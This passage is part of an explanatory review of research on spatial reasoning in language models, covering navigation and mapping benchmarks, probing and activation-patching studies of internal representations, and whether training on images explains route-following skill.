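At each step, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write out a map of the objects observed so far, with each object's coordinates relative to the starting point and the direction it faced. They scored the final maps on positions, compass directions between pairs of objects, and facing, then averaged the three for an overall score. With text observations, GPT-5.2's maps averaged 80.0% overall and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 81.4%. With image observations, the averages were 32.2% and 52.1%.

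The score for positions is

(K / N) × e^(−RMSE / L)

where K of the N objects are on the map, RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and L is the objects' typical distance from the origin. GPT-5.2 scored 75.1% on this measure in text. If its maps included every object, that corresponds to an error of roughly 29% of L, or about two squares for objects that are typically seven squares away. Such a map would be good enough to find the right part of a room but not always the right side of a table.

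The maps also lost correct information. At every step, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each object's position on the map had become less accurate since the step before. In the text version, accuracy had fallen in about a third of the checks. The researchers interpret this as a failure to maintain beliefs, in which the model overwrites good information with bad.

That may be too harsh for the text version. After the first description in the lamp example, a model could reasonably write (0, 2) for the lamp at one step and (0, 1) at the next. If the lamp is at (0, 2), this counts as a loss, even though the model had only guessed the position. Facing, which the text gives outright whenever the agent can determine it, was much more stable, with GPT-5.2's maps passing 96.7% of those checks and Gemini 3 Pro's passing 90.8%. So some of the lost positions were probably guesses that happened to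 be right and were later replaced with wrong ones. Facing was also unstable in the image version, so this explanation is less convincing there.

Zhang and colleagues then put the true map in the prompt, and both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly. Most of the models' mistakes in the main experiment must therefore have come from finding and placing the objects.

### Objects moved in secret

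In another test, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects after the first exploration. The models, which still had their earlier observations, had to explore again and report what had changed. The researchers scored how well the models identified the changes using F1, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
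|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects (F1, %) | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Identifying turned objects (F1, %) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Accuracy of new positions (%) | 69.7 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 63.1 |
| Turned objects still given their old facing (%) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |

In text, both models found nearly all the changes and placed the moved objects almost as accurately as they had placed objects the first time, so the old layout did little to reduce their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found that the remaining errors in text pointed only slightly towards the objects' old positions.

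This is evidence of situated competence, but the test is easier than it sounds. A model can often detect that an object has been turned by comparing two sentences about which way the object faces. The models were also asked to look for changes, which is presumably easier than noticing one while navigating to a destination.

### Trouble with left and right

Two other text-only benchmarks from early 2026 suggest that models are weak at the egocentric reasoning these agents need. In one of them, *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), people described photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms, and models answered 485 questions about the descriptions. The strongest model in the main comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 88.7% when the descriptions used fixed directions such as north, but only 58.7% when they were egocentric.

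A typical error involves a person lying on their back with their head to the north. Their left hand points east, but models tended to answer west, as if the person were standing and facing north. Jiang, Qin and Li take this as evidence that models rely on words that often occur together, such as "left" and "west", instead of working out the geometry.

The egocentric score comes from only 46 questions, but the mix of questions doesn't fully explain it. On simple questions about where things are, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 12 of 28 right from egocentric descriptions and 50 of 56 right from those with fixed directions. The benchmark also counts phrases such as "to the left of the bed" as egocentric. These can mean the bed's own left or the viewer's, so some of the errors may come from ambiguous descriptions. None of the 46 questions requires the model to change perspective. The questions that do came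 with the other descriptions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 86% of them correctly.

Jiang, Qin and Li also argue that models cannot integrate many relations into one layout, citing as evidence that models sometimes scored lower with complete descriptions than with incomplete ones. Their results for computer-generated scenes are mixed. Four of seven models did worse with complete descriptions of flat scenes, but only two did worse with complete descriptions of three-dimensional scenes.

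*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested more directly whether models can keep track of their heading. A model reads a series of moves and gives the coordinates where they end. Suppose it starts at (0, 0), facing north, and reads "right 2, forward 1". If "right" and "forward" are fixed directions on the grid, it ends at (2, 1). If they depend on its heading, it turns right to face east, walks two squares, and then walks one more, ending at (3, 0).

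The table shows how often two models got the final position right in the egocentric version. There were about 25 routes of each length.

| Moves in the route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72b | 100% | 56% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 72% | 68% | 44% |

Qwen's results decline almost as if it had a 50% chance of mishandling each move after the first, which would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Such a model could not keep track of its own heading for long in Manhattan, but in VELMA the verbaliser does this for it.

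The models' written reasoning shows errors in working out or using the direction they were facing. GPT-4o, facing west, once concluded that a right turn would leave it facing east, when the answer is north. Other models worked out the new heading correctly but ignored it at the next move, as if "right" always meant east. These errors were much rarer with fixed directions, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

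Gemini 3 Pro made no errors on these routes and also solved harder versions, with arbitrarily long routes and turns that did not follow the grid. So the weakness that Sidhu and Hockenmaier found in older models is not a permanent limit of learning from text descriptions. Egocentric questions were not always harder. GPT-4o scored 96.0 out of 100 on locating blocks relative to itself, but 65.5 on locating one block relative to another.

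Tracking a heading may also be easy for a model. A model with under a billion parameters converted compass routes into left and right turns without error after training on 3,000 examples. Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can combine such skills. When Sidhu and Hockenmaier had it follow a route and then describe how two groups of blocks lay relative to each other, with other blocks as distractions, its score for the spatial terms fell to 0.62 out of 1. It sometimes confused similar shapes or mixed up front and back.

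### Single answers and whole routes

A model might know a layout and still be unable to plan a route through it. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) gave three chat models complete descriptions of mazes, leaving nothing to explore, and asked for the whole route at once. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three models, solved 96% of mazes three squares wide, 6% of those ten squares wide and none of the larger ones.

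The same models could answer many single questions about mazes they could not solve. In mazes ten squares wide, GPT-4o completed no routes but chose the right direction towards the goal 76% of the time and the right branch at a junction 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The models could also list the open squares in a row almost perfectly at every maze size, so they had no trouble reading the descriptions.

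As on the street routes, some of this collapse occurs because completing a route requires a correct choice at every junction. In mazes ten squares wide, the models chose the correct branch 48% of the time when junctions were tested in isolation. With about 5.5 junctions per route, that accuracy would lead them to complete about 2% of routes, which matches the observed rate.

But the models also chose less accurately while planning a route than when asked about a single junction. Their accuracy fell from 48% to 30% in these mazes, and from 40% to 12% in mazes thirty squares wide. Jiang, Luo and Meng attribute this to the difficulty of combining several skills over a long plan. The design of the mazes may also have contributed. They have no loops, so after a wrong turn the only correct choice is to go back, which the models almost never did. One early mistake could therefore make every later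 choice count as wrong, even if the model was no worse at judging junctions. However, the models also increasingly jumped between squares that were not next to each other, which suggests that they lost track of where they were.

Software could do much of the navigating. GPT-4o's success rate in mazes seven squares wide rose from 2% to 94% when a program walked along the corridors, backed out of dead ends and left the model only the choice of branch at each junction. A similar program that did not indicate junctions or back out of dead ends achieved only 8%, although it queried the model about as often. Street and indoor interfaces provide much the same help as the first program. Even with that help, success fell to nearly zero in the largest mazes.

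### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement in results reflects differences between generations of models. On the same egocentric routes, GPT-4o got 71% of final positions right and Gemini 3 Pro got all of them right. The models in *SpatialText* mostly have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the maze tests used chat models from 2024, so their failures are not evidence against GPT-5.2's ability. GPT-5.2 is in turn older than GPT-6 Astra, which completed most of its indoor routes from camera images.

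The newer models also differ from the older ones in writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them record a heading or eliminate positions one by one. Such reasoning does not help every model. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on described household scenes. On questions about viewpoint, a prompt to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points but lowered the small Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found something similar when they added one worked example with full reasoning. On egocentric routes in three dimensions, Qwen-72b's accuracy rose from 36% to 75%, while the seven-billion-parameter version's fell from 53% to 19%. A weak model may copy the form of the reasoning and make more errors with every line.

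In a short test on the mazes, the reasoning model o3-mini completed 40% of those seven squares wide, far more than GPT-4o, but only 7% at ten squares and none at fifteen. The sample was small and the researchers had set the model's reasoning effort to low, so the result is weak evidence of what a reasoning model can do at full effort.

Performance also depends on the form of the description. DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% of small mazes from lists of coordinates, 53% from descriptions in ordinary words, 30% from maps drawn with text characters and 5% from pictures. A low score may therefore be partly a failure to decode the format. High scores also call for caution, because a model that does well with neat phrases such as "front-left, near" may do worse with the looser descriptions that people write.

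Pan, Liao and colleagues suggest that text itself is the obstacle. All the capable models they tested did far worse on questions about viewpoint than on simple facts about objects, and people who read the same descriptions scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. They conclude that text overloads working memory. But in the text version of *Theory of Space*, people scored 82.1% when asked where one object was as seen from another. The two tests differ in many ways, and people in the second could choose what to look at. Still, a score of exactly zero in every language may mean that something else was wrong with the questions or the required answers. The result is too odd to excuse the models' failures.

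Performance falls as tasks get longer and places get larger, but by very different amounts. When GPT-5.2 worked from scripted records, its average score fell only from 92.3% with two rooms to 86.5% with four. Each of those questions requires one answer, whereas a maze route requires many correct moves in a row.

### What a map written on request can show

The written maps in *Theory of Space* are better evidence that models can build a layout than GPT-4's drawing of its route through a house in NavGPT, because the NavGPT prompt had already supplied the headings and distances. The models in *Theory of Space* had only coarse descriptions from changing viewpoints, and their maps were fairly accurate on average over 100 scenes. They must have been able to combine observations, at least when asked to.

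It is less clear whether the models had built a map before they were asked for one. The full record of the exploration was still available to them, so they could have worked out the layout only after the request. In the same way, a person could draw a map from a diary of a walk years later, even if they hadn't known during the walk how the streets fitted together.

Asking the models to write a map before answering questions slightly lowered their scores. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal picture of the rooms is richer than the map it writes. They may be right, but the model may instead have worked out each answer directly from the relevant descriptions, without forming a complete picture of the rooms. In that case, writing the map only gave it another chance to make mistakes.

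In the text version, models tended to score higher on scenes they had mapped better, with correlations of 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. Map quality statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores. This correlation does not show that the answers came from the map, because exploring a scene badly would lead to both a poor map and poor answers.

There is even less evidence about how models choose their moves. Zhang and colleagues also showed the models an empty plan and asked which marked points they had not yet seen. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.2% to GPT-5.2's 64.5%, and it also explored more thoroughly. We would expect this if the models used what they knew they hadn't seen to decide where to go, but a comparison of two models can't establish that they did.

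A stronger test would be to edit the map a model has written and see whether its moves change. Suppose the model has written that the lamp is in the north room, and researchers change this to the south room while leaving the earlier descriptions in place. If the model then goes south to find the lamp, the written map influences its moves. If it still goes north, it is relying on the descriptions or on some internal state that the written map does not control. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations only with evidence from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

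## What models represent internally about places and relations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. If a model works out where the lamp is before anyone asks it to draw a map, the result must be somewhere in these numbers. Researchers can look for it by reading the activations or by changing them, and the two methods support different conclusions.

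### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program, separate from the model, that predicts some fact from the model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. To find the lamp's east–west coordinate y, it computes

ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations for a token, and w and b are numbers that researchers fit to examples with known answers. They then test the probe on new examples and often report

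R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, ȳ.

A probe's high R² shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the prompt contains the words "the agent is at (3, 2)", the activations will contain information about those coordinates whether or not the model uses it, and a probe can learn to extract it.

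To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether its answers follow. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the usual score, where "clean" is the first prompt, "corrupted" is the second, and P is the probability of the clean prompt's answer:

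(P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Suppose the clean prompt puts the lamp in the north room and the corrupted prompt puts it in the south room. The model gives "north" a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt and 0.1 after the corrupted one. If patching raises the probability after the corrupted prompt to 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the patched activations carry most of the information the answer depends on.

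*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to relations such as "right of" and "above". Adding one of these directions to the activations just before the model named an object's location tended to shift the answer to match. This shows that the model uses the direction when it answers, but a change made so late might only make the word "right" more likely, without moving the object in any internal representation of the layout.

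Negative results are harder to interpret, because a model may store several copies of the same information. If researchers disable one copy and the model's behavior doesn't change, it may be using another.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

The most detailed causal evidence comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which tested 11 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in 14 settings. Each prompt stated two relations among three things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then answered a question, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice, in one word and without writing out any reasoning. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

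Qin and colleagues then recombined activations from different prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments. The first experiment used a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve". If the model had labelled Eve as "daughter of Daisy", the label should move with the activations, and the model should give Daisy as Eve's mother. If the model instead stores a family structure and attaches names to places in it, Eve should take Beth's place.

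After Eve took Beth's place, the model named Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, and it still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. The model had therefore remembered more than the order of the words. Word order alone would have given it "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve to Carol. Swapping the signals that mark the positions of "Alice" and "Beth" in the text made little difference.

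A further experiment suggests that the activations for a name are roughly a sum:

a(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

Qin and colleagues recorded the model's activations for the same name in two roles, first and last in the chain, and subtracted one set from the other. This cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. When they added that difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if the two had changed places. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides related evidence from another open model, OLMo-2-13B. Patches that represented roles separately from the items that fill them had almost exactly the same effect on the model's answers as ordinary patches.

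### Links or coordinates

The model might store such a structure as separate links, one for each stated relation, and combine them when it is asked a question. Or it might combine the relations as it reads and give each person a position in a shared coordinate system, as path integration does for a traveller.

To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues used two prompts, A and B, that differed only in the first relation. They copied the activations for the second relation, from "has daughter" up to "Carol", from prompt B into prompt A.

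| | Prompt A | Prompt B | A with the second relation from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First relation | Alice has daughter Beth | Alice has mother Beth | from A |
| Second relation | Beth has daughter Carol | Beth has daughter Carol | from B |
| Carol is Alice's... | granddaughter | sister | granddaughter if the model stores links, sister if it stores coordinates |

Generations can serve as coordinates here, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one step below her mother. In prompt A, Beth is Alice's daughter, so Beth's daughter Carol is at −2. In prompt B, Beth is at +1, so Carol is at 0. If Carol's activations contained her coordinate, transplanting them from prompt B into prompt A would carry over the 0 and make her Alice's sister. If they contained only "daughter of Beth", she would still be Alice's granddaughter, because Beth is Alice's daughter in prompt A.

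The models mostly answered "granddaughter", and results were similar across models and settings. Qin and colleagues conclude that models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it.

There were exceptions, particularly in family trees. When the researchers reversed the transplant and put prompt A's second relation into prompt B, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, as the coordinate account predicts. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, although both prompts stated it identically. Coordinates would explain this too, since Beth would be at +1 and Carol at −2, three generations apart instead of one. But with the same altered activations, the model's answers to other questions fit the link account. The model therefore seems to hold some combined information as well as the links, and Qin and colleagues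 do not know what determines which it uses.

They also edited the memory that the model uses to retrieve information about earlier words when processing later ones. After one such edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers. The edit changed how the model looked up a name, so the underlying structure may have been intact. But the result shows that the model doesn't use a single consistent representation of the family in which every relation can be read in both directions.

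### From family trees to streets

The 14 settings fall into four families: kinship, ordering, signed interaction (one gene activates or represses another) and equivalence. None involves two-dimensional space, so applying the result to a street plan is an inference.

Three of the ordering settings concern places. In one, the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, and the model has to judge whether the station is west of the library. Another uses north and south, and the third uses ahead and behind. But a line of buildings has the same logic as a line of people arranged by height, so a model could answer without treating "east" as a direction in space. A street plan adds a second dimension, and an agent moving through it has a heading that changes with every turn.

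The evidence from these three settings is also less clear than that from family trees. The role-swapping experiment gave unexpected results in all three, possibly because words after the place names carried a second copy of the information. The test of whether models represent links or coordinates may also be weaker here. If the library is west of the museum and the museum is east of the station, the library could be east or west of the station, so the right answer is "Unknown". Qin and colleagues report that models often fail to give this answer in such comparisons. A model that represents coordinates might therefore have given the same answer as one that represents links.

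Even so, separate links would be enough for a good deal of navigation. Suppose a model reads that the café is one block north of the bank, the museum is two blocks east of the café, and the station is one block south of the museum. Writing each link as (blocks east, blocks north), the model can add them when someone asks the way from the bank to the station:

(0, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, −1) = (2, 0)

Suppose a description implies that the station is two blocks east of the bank, but no sentence directly relates the two. A model that stores links between places could work this out by following a chain of links. A model that stores coordinates would have put the bank at (0, 0) and the station at (2, 0) while reading, and would get the same answer by subtraction. If the street between the café and the museum closed, the model that stores links could drop that link and search for another chain.

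A cognitive map can consist entirely of links, because links can also support routes that nobody has described. The experiments come closest to this sum in a setting with exact ages, where one person is a year older than a second, who is a year older than a third.

A model that stores links between places has to combine them when it answers. The bank and the station are only two blocks apart, but the model has to go through three links to connect them, and if it must answer in one word, it has only a fixed number of layers to do this. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and models that write out their reasoning may do better partly because they have more room for this search. Written reasoning can also change what the model has stored, since the model can look up each new sentence. NavGPT's agent wrote out its reasoning at every step, so a finding about one-word answers may not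 apply to it.

If models store links, that would also fit the odd result in *Theory of Space* that models answered slightly worse after first writing a map. But those models had to place 12 objects rather than three, and researchers can't inspect their internals in this way.

### Random walks and shortest paths

A language model can also form something much more like a map with coordinates. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on text about four-by-four grids. Every grid had new two-letter names for its squares, so the models could not memorise a layout. A typical text, "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH gh", describes a walk from one named square to the next.

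One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second was given a walk that visited each of the 16 squares once and had to write the shortest path between two of them. A third began as a copy of the second and then trained on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the full walk.

In the random-walk model, a linear probe could recover a square's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8 of 12. Baumgartner and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this information. They gave it walks that return to their starting point, such as east, north, west, south, and the model had to name the starting square at the end. At a chosen layer, they set the activations of all past direction words to zero. On loops of four to twelve steps, the model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers and always succeeded when they did it at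 layer 8 or later. By then, it had evidently moved the information it needed from the direction words to other parts of the text.

In the models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, erasing the direction words reduced performance at every layer, though less and less towards the final layers. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as continuous dependence on the route.

| Model | Its own task | Larger grids | Needs the direction words |
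|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | over 96% of next steps valid after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps valid (5 × 5) | until about layer 8 |
| Shortest paths after a complete tour | 100% | 3.6% of paths from edge to edge (5 × 5) | at all layers |
| Shortest paths after random walks | over 97% | 42.2% on average (5 × 5), 17.4% (6 × 6) | at all layers |

The percentages for the first model are not comparable with the others, because finding a valid next step is much easier than finding a whole shortest path. The random-walk model, which had the clearest map, did no planning because it never had to reach a goal. None of the models that planned had such a clear map.

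The erasure test is also inconclusive because it removes everything stored at the direction words, which could include a map. The shortest-path models may have kept spatial information there, while the random-walk model moved it to the names of the squares. Their internal layouts make this less likely, since the second model represented squares on opposite sides of the grid's central axis almost identically. That would be a serious error in a map, but it may have been a useful shortcut on the very regular tours in its training data.

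After two or three steps, the random-walk model tended to use a shortcut, predicting a reversal of the last move, which is always valid. Its accuracy was 100% at first, fell to 71% at around 11 steps, and recovered once it had read enough of the walk to rely on its map. A model can therefore have both a map and a shortcut, and use one or the other depending on how much it has read.

These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, whose models were up to several hundred times larger, had trained on ordinary text, and read only two relations at a time. Together, the two sets of results suggest that how models represent space depends on the training data and the task. The small Llama that Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned for Street View may not resemble the shortest-path models, even though it also learned from routes to a goal, because it had first trained on a vast amount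 of other text and its training included its own wrong turns.

### Maps that may go unused

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on sentences about a single invented city. The city is 100 kilometres across, with a road every kilometre and 1,024 named places. The first training sentences gave the distance and direction from one place to another. They covered 80% of the possible pairs and included no coordinates. On the remaining pairs, the model's distances were wrong by 0.11% on average and its directions by less than 1%.

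Xia and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict each place's coordinates from the activations for its name. On places it had not trained on, the probe was off by an average of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres when the same method was used before the model read about the city. Distances between the places' activations also closely matched distances on the map, so the layout did not come from the probe.

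In the second stage, the model was trained on descriptions of shortest routes along the roads. It generated the exact shortest route 83.6% of the time between two places that had each appeared in training only on routes to or from a main group of places. It never did so for places that had appeared on no training route, although its routes tended to begin and end in roughly the right area. A probe could also estimate the agent's position along a route, with an average error of 3 kilometres.

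The model did much worse when researchers changed the route partway through. They took 10,000 routes it had planned correctly and replaced the road at one important step with a different road. The model's next choice of road was valid in only 11.9% of cases, and the model ended up an average of 27 kilometres from its destination. It recovered more often at junctions where many of the training routes turned. This suggests that it depended heavily on familiar sequences of roads, even though a probe could read its position.

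Xia and colleagues showed that a model can have an accurate map of places, as measured by a probe, and still navigate poorly. Their result does not prove that the model failed to use its map. An error of 3 kilometres spans several roads in a city with one every kilometre, so the map may have been too coarse to show which road the agent was on. They also didn't change the activations to see whether the routes would change too.

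This map also differs from the one a text-driven agent would need. Qwen had learned the city through training and lost its general language ability in the process. An agent in an unfamiliar building has to form any map from the descriptions in its prompt.

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 models could steer an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid. The prompt gave the positions of the agent and the goal in one of six formats, including coordinates, a grid drawn in characters, and prose. The largest model reached the goal in 98% of trials when it received coordinates in JSON. The eight-billion-parameter model reached it in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates, but in no more than 30% with any format that did not use coordinates. Random moves reached the goal in about 10% of trials.

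Martorell then searched the eight-billion-parameter model for individual units, single numbers in its activations, that tracked the agent's position in every format. Of these, 448 tracked the east–west coordinate and 258 tracked the north–south coordinate. No unit stood for one particular square in all six formats. Rats' brains do have cells for particular places, called "place cells", each of which is active when the animal is in a certain spot. Another 286 units in the model indicated whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal.

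Silencing these units made almost no difference:

| Units silenced | Trials | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59% |
| Units that track whether a move is correct | 100 | 55% |
| Units that track position | 50 | 62% |

With so few trials, differences of this size could easily be chance. The position was therefore decodable from units the model did not need for the task. Martorell suggests that information specific to each format was enough. The units that tracked correct moves in the JSON format made up about 60% of the total, and when he tried to silence them all, the model stopped producing coherent output.

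The format of this test matters because a JSON prompt gives the agent's coordinates and the goal's as numbers. The model only has to compare them, going right if the goal's first number is larger, so an internal map would not help. The same units might matter if the model had to work out its position from a series of descriptions, as in *Theory of Space*.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to this, in which a model reads a starting position and a list of moves and picks the final position. In English, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 62% of the time and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 2%. Yet a linear probe recovered the final coordinates about equally well from both, with an R² of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.39 for Llama.

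Llama's 2% is far below what guessing would be expected to yield on a multiple-choice test, so although the model appears to have information it doesn't use, it may instead have failed to answer in the required form. An R² of 0.4 is also modest, with errors of almost two squares on average. An and colleagues found that spatial information in the middle layers could influence the answers but faded before the final layers. For questions about rotation and changes of viewpoint, their probes found almost nothing, and Qwen's answers were near chance. This is consistent with the trouble older models had with left and right in behavioural tests.

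### Agents that learned by moving

Agents that learned to navigate by practice provide further evidence. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents in digital copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or language. Each received only its goal's position and its own position and heading, all relative to where it had started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by ten degrees, or stop, and it earned rewards for getting closer to the goal. Nothing in its design was specific to maps, and its memory was a list of numbers that it updated at every step.

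These agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. They tended to follow walls, and their paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest ones, measured by SPL. Without memory, they almost always failed. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of walking.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by copying it at the end of a trip into a second agent and sending that agent on the same trip. The second agent's SPL was 85.0%. It cut out the first agent's detours and crossed areas the first had never visited. It did equally well in the opposite direction, from the goal back to the start. The transplanted memory changed where the second agent went, so this experiment was an intervention, not just a probe.

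The memory accounts for only part of the improvement from 62.9% to 85.0%. Second agents given an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than those given the real one. That is a substantial gain from information about a single trip, but the remaining nine points or so must have come from something else, perhaps the second agent's own training.

The researchers could also decode floor plans from the memories. The overlap between the predicted and actual free space was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. The plans were rough but sometimes included corridor walls the agent had never touched.

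Like GPT-4 in NavGPT, the agents did not have to track their own movements, because a sensor added these up for them. They learned where the obstacles were and built the floor plan in their memories themselves.

Acting was clearly enough to form a map here, with no language at all, and followers of Brooks or *The Embodied Mind* might take this as evidence that maps come from acting. But acting isn't necessary, at least on a small grid, because the random-walk GPT-2 formed its coordinates by reading records of walks it had not chosen.

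The difficulty of the task may matter more. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths, succeeded every time in that house, and failed every time in new ones. They also found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents with depth cameras, which had more information than the blind agents. They conjecture that an agent builds a map only when the training offers no easier solution.

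If that is right, a helpful interface could make a model less likely to learn a map. The fine-tuned Llama in Street View may be an example, given how much its verbaliser did for it. But none of these experiments examined a model's internal representations while it followed a street instruction, so we don't know whether that Llama or GPT-4 represented the streets beyond the next turn.

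## Whether visual training or memorised text explains the skill

GPT-4 may not have learned to follow routes from ordinary prose. It was also trained on images, and its training text may have included descriptions of Manhattan's street plan, directions through those streets, or the test routes themselves. Showing that navigation skill emerges from language training requires a model trained without images and a task that is new to it.

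### What GPT-4 had seen

Schumann and colleagues describe the model in VELMA, their Street View system, as having "no vision capabilities". That was true of the version of GPT-4 available to outside researchers in mid-2023. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that OpenAI had not yet opened GPT-4's image interface to the public, so people could send it only text.

But GPT-4 had trained on images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls it a "large multimodal model". In the system card for the version with image input, OpenAI wrote that training ended in 2022 and that the process was the same for both versions. GPT-4 received no images in the navigation tests, but because of this training it was like a person who has lost their sight rather than one blind from birth.

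The technical report also lists exam scores for "GPT-4 (no vision)". The label most naturally means that the same model took the exams without the pictures, rather than that a separate text-only version existed. If so, these scores do not show how GPT-4 would have done without training on images.

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training data and methods, so outsiders don't know how many pictures it trained on or whether they included street scenes. Nobody has shown that learning to match pictures with captions improves navigation from written descriptions. It could help, because matching a photograph with a caption such as "a man to the left of a bus" gives a model practice with the word "left" that text alone cannot provide.

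### Models that trained only on text

GPT-3 and Mixtral were trained only on text, so their results in VELMA are clearer evidence of whether the skill depends on visual training. GPT-3 completed 6.8% of the Touchdown routes and Mixtral 6.5%, both over thirty times the rate for random moves. On the Map2seq routes, they completed 9.2% and 8.0%. A model can evidently learn some of this skill without training on images.

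However, these scores are easier to explain by shortcuts than GPT-4's. A script that goes forward by default and makes four or five real decisions per route would match GPT-3 if it were right only 51 to 58% of the time on Touchdown and 55 to 62% on Map2seq. Matching GPT-4 on Map2seq would require much higher accuracy. The untrained result that is hardest to attribute to crude cues therefore comes from GPT-4, which had been trained on images.

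GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 may not come from those images. GPT-4 also improved on earlier models in tests where pictures are irrelevant. According to OpenAI, it scored 80.9 on DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, compared with 64.1 for GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, it scored 298 out of 400 both with and without vision, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. Following a route in VELMA requires careful reading, so a better reader should complete more routes. Image training may also have helped, but the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate its effect.

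A small Llama model fine-tuned by Schumann and colleagues has the best text-only result in Street View, with about twice GPT-4's completion rate on Map2seq. The landmark detector was trained on images, but the model that chose the moves was not. This shows that a text-only model can learn to follow described routes fairly well. It is weaker evidence that the skill emerges without navigation training, because the model was fine-tuned on thousands of routes.

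### The same questions with and without image training

Comparing closely related models is a better way to estimate the effect of images. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SiT-Bench, which has 3,892 questions about scenes described only in text. The scenes include streets, rooms, floor plans and robot workspaces, and the descriptions often give distances and angles. In one type of question, a model reads descriptions of several overlapping views and must count each object only once. For instance, a mixer in the middle of the north view may be the same mixer that appears on the left of the east view.

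People scored 74.4% on the whole test, and random guessing would score 27.3%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%. Guo and colleagues also tested several text-only Qwen models and the corresponding vision models, giving all of them only text. The table gives their scores on the full test and on its 900 navigation and planning questions.

| Models compared | All questions: text-only | All questions: vision | Navigation: text-only | Navigation: vision |
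|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 34.8% | 35.5% | 45.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 42.6% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 34.7% | 38.7% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with written reasoning | 42.3% | 43.7% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.9% | 42.1% | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, with written reasoning | 45.0% | 45.7% | 58.8% | 59.1% |

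The vision model did better overall in every comparison, by up to 4.2 points. With this many questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about one point, so the gaps of 0.6 or 0.7 points may not be real, but the larger ones probably are.

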